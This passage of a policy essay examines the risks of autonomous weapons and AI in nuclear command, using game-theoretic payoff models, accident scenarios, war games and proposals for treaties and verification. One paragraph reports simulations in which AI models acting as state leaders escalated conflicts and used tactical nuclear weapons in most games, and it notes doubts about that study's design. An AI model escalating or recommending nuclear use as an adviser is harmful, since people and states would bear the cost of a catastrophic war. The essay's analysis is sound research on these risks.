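More information can increase the risk of disaster. With the same two hostile teams, the risk rises from zero to a third if each learns its own capability, and to about 42 per cent if each also learns the other's. A leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety to stay ahead.

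This model does not include regime type, but enmity could partly stand in for it. An American president who thinks a Chinese victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe will accept more risk, and so will a Chinese leader who thinks the same of an American victory.

The finding about information concerns a different kind of knowledge from the two-state game, in which ignorance feeds the race, so the two need not conflict. A state may frighten its rival into hurrying by revealing how good its targeting software is, but may calm it by showing that crews must approve each attack. The 2013 model also assumes that the race ends when one side wins, whereas armies update their drones every few months and no side wins permanently.

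*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the bleaker conclusion that both countries cut safety to the minimum. It treats a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by how strong the rivalry is, so a country that slows down for safety always loses security if the other carries on. This matches the two-state game with a low *c*. The result depends on leaving a country's own accidents out of its security. The reason given is that defeat is an immediate danger and losing control of AI a later one, but this fits autonomous weapons poorly because they could hit the wrong target on their first day of use.

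Other recent models leave more room for restraint, although they concern superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to build it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, as two states with *c* = 4 would. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. The danger to the racer itself matters a great deal in such reasoning. In the two-state game, if accidents under mutual delegation lowered each side's payoff by 3 instead of 1, a state with *c* = 4 would not delegate even if the other did, because its payoff would be −7 if it followed and −6 if it didn't.

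### Accidents at machine speed

Altmann and Sauer worry most about a crisis in which two swarms face each other at close range. The software on each side has to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame and fire back, and the other swarm would then respond to a real attack. Nobody could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact, because neither side would share its software with the other.

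They compare such a crisis with runaway interactions between civilian programs. In April 2011 the pricing software of two booksellers on Amazon drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook up to $23.7 million. In May 2010 high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden collapse of American share prices. Stock exchanges can halt trading during such a collapse, but, as Scharre told 80,000 Hours, armies have no way to call a timeout.

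NTI's *Risky Business* reports Michael Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory, and that leaders afraid of a quick defeat might automate their nuclear forces.

Autonomy could also calm a crisis. Officers in war games retaliate less for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft, which The Forge, an Australian defence site, describes as stabilising. But those drones were remotely controlled, and restraint after losing one aircraft does not show that two swarms would stop shooting. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argued that researchers had hardly tested the claim that AI makes deterrence less stable.

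Newer war games have begun to examine accidental escalation involving AI. In autumn 2025, Stanford's Hoover Institution ran one in which an AI-enabled defensive system malfunctioned and sent a crisis over Taiwan out of control, according to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* by Keating (2026), a journalist who took part. The organisers scripted the malfunction, so the game could show how officials cope with such an accident but not how likely one is.

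Other researchers let AI models play the leaders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in which models ran eight imaginary states. All five models tested escalated in some way, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) reports that models in a King's College London study used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games, though a researcher at the RAND Corporation questioned whether the design encouraged escalation.

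The RAND researcher's doubt looks reasonable, because in League and Dawson's *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) two nuclear-armed AI players with a bitter border dispute at first avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. We can learn from such games about chatbots that advise leaders, but little about the software in a drone, which does not deliberate about strategy.

### Nuclear states that doubt their own arsenals

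In his 2026 article, Horowitz gives more weight to a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, than to its regime type. The more confident a state is, he argues, the less reason it has to run risks with AI in its nuclear forces, because AI offers speed and endurance but is somewhat less reliable. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a single attack may accept the lower reliability. He names North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, as states that might be tempted to automate. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made an earlier version of the argument in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019).

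Conventional AI could create this insecurity. Drones that watch mobile missile launchers and sensors that listen for submarines in narrow seas might persuade a rival that it could no longer hide its weapons, making it more willing to automate their launch. Horowitz doubts that such tracking will work soon. An attacker would have to find every launcher at once and hit them all before they moved, and undersea drones have little power and poor communications. But a government may automate launch out of fear before anyone has shown that the tracking works.

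North Korea and Pakistan are both autocracies by V-Dem's measure, so comparing them cannot show whether a weak arsenal or an autocratic regime makes a state more willing to automate. China could provide a better test because it is enlarging its arsenal quickly while its regime stays much the same. Horowitz notes that bigger arsenals could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If he is right, China should become less tempted to automate. If distrust of soldiers matters more, the extra warheads should not affect that temptation.

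He also expects risk to change with time. People tend to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after some accidents, until experience brings their trust in line with its performance. The early period is the most dangerous because overconfident leaders underestimate accidents. In the two-state game, a state with *c* = 4 that believed mutual delegation would cause no accidents would delegate when *p* is above 1/3 instead of 1/2.

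AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will probably never let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders generally want to keep their options open. But in a crisis, giving up an option can make a threat more believable, as when a driver in a game of chicken throws the steering wheel out the window.

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this on British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO not to help. Some versions included an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons, either through an automated system or through people, while others included only a vague threat. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. There was some, though inconsistent, evidence in all three studies that automation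 made threats more credible or effective.

Members of the public who read the automated threat also saw Russia as more threatening, wanted more military spending and were less keen on nuclear disarmament than those who read the vague one. They may have been reacting partly to the explicit nuclear threat rather than to the automation. Still, the result suggests how automation in one state could lead a democratic rival to build up its arms, by shifting public opinion there. An automated threat also works only if the enemy knows about it, whereas a state gains from hiding its drones' settings.

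### Should a state match its rivals?

Work's case for matching a rival that lets machines decide to kill is partly about regime type, because he expected autocracies to do this. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* calls fully autonomous weapons necessary for defending the island, where jamming could make communication impossible. That argument would be just as strong if China were a democracy with the same jammers.

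The military value of such weapons is less certain. In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas (2026) reports a war game in which long-range undersea drones helped with surveillance, mines and swarm attacks at chokepoints. They were vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait, and he judged them useful but not decisive. Being the only side to delegate may therefore be worth less than the 3 points assigned to it in the earlier game.

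Falling behind may also be less harmful than it seems. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a rival's dependence on autonomy is a weakness that an enemy can exploit by corrupting its data, deceiving its sensors or manipulating its behaviour. This is a good reason not to copy a rival's haste, though it applies more to a state with strong electronic warfare than to one that is running out of pilots.

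Unilateral restraint works only if the rival can see it, and it works best against a rival that would also hold back if it felt safe. Against a rival that would delegate regardless, a state that holds back simply loses 6. Democracies may be better able to make their restraint visible. The United States publishes its directive, its officials answer to Congress, and a policy of removing operators would be hard to keep out of the newspapers for long. James Morrow's finding that ratifying a treaty is informative about a democracy's conduct, but not an autocracy's, also suggests this advantage. But openness can reveal eagerness to delegate too, as it has in Washington since January 2026.

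A state can also reduce what it would lose by keeping human operators. If it lost 4 instead of 6 by being the only side with operators, a state with *c* = 4 would not delegate even if it were certain that its rival had, since −4 is better than −5. The fibre-optic cables that keep Ukrainian pilots connected under jamming have a similar effect. Better cables, interceptors and protected control posts help under any regime and work without trust between governments.

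### Can rivals reassure each other?

Confidence-building measures are less formal than arms control. They include sharing information, inviting observers, agreeing on rules for encounters between forces, and limiting exercises or readiness. Horowitz proposes an agreement for autonomous systems modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other about naval movements and slightly lowered the risk of accidental conflict. A government whose drone malfunctioned could tell its rival before the rival mistook the malfunction for an attack.

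Such a message might be hard to believe, because outsiders can check little about a software fault. Horowitz therefore expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. The information could also help a rival improve its own weapons. But the 1972 agreement was between a democracy and a one-party dictatorship, so states with opposite regimes can agree on such measures. The two sides needed a common interest in avoiding an unintended war.

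Sixty countries have endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. In September 2025 an international commission of experts recommended a permanent dialogue on military AI and a ban on letting AI authorise nuclear strikes. CIGI's article compares advocating such measures now to "screaming into the void". Horowitz adds that the states least confident in their nuclear arsenals would be the least willing to promise human control of launches, although their promises would matter most.

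Verification would help by changing each side's estimate of *p*. *The Manhattan Trap* argues generally that verification doesn't change the payoffs, so each side would still race if it found the other racing. It also draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal enough to endanger the state being inspected. Targeting software is hard to inspect safely, since the code that shows whether a human must approve an attack may also show an enemy how to fool the weapon.

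Altmann and Sauer suggest checking after the event instead, which avoids inspecting the software. Weapons would carry a "glass box" that recorded the data passing between the machine and its operators. If someone suspected an illegal attack, the state would hand the encrypted records to an international body. This would work better for large drones that fly home than for small ones that blow themselves up, since the explosion would probably destroy the recorder and a jammed drone could not transmit its records before impact.

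Verification is even harder for AI that advises commanders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no method exists for checking whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

Regime type matters more for verification than for confidence-building. Journalists, courts and legislators in a democracy might expose a breach that inspectors missed, while an autocracy could hide the same breach more easily. A democracy might refuse a treaty because it expected to be the only side caught, even if it was willing to keep humans in charge of decisions to kill.

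### What a treaty would have to do

If breaking a treaty added 2 to the cost of delegating, a casualty-averse state with *c* = 2 would behave like a cautious one with *c* = 4 and would no longer delegate first. States that are already cautious need no penalty. The treaty would only have to convince each of them that the other was more likely than not to comply, so it could work with imperfect verification. Desperate states would each have to believe that the chance of the other cheating was no more than one in six, so governments of every kind have a reason to negotiate before a war.

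Altmann and Sauer wanted a binding ban on deploying and using autonomous weapons before a clear divide formed between states that had them and states that didn't. They thought a moratorium would be too easy to break and a voluntary code of conduct wouldn't help prevent escalation. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argued again that the strategic and ethical risks outweighed the military benefits. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have fitted thousands of drones with AI guidance, and the parties to the CCW have agreed only to work on a possible accord by 2028.

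A ban also has to define the weapons it covers. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that regulators should ask how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous. A treaty on that basis might let a drone finish an attack on a tank its pilot had marked, but limit how far and how long a drone could search by itself. Investigators could sometimes check such limits from wreckage, flight times and the distance between a launch site and a victim, without asking either government for its code.
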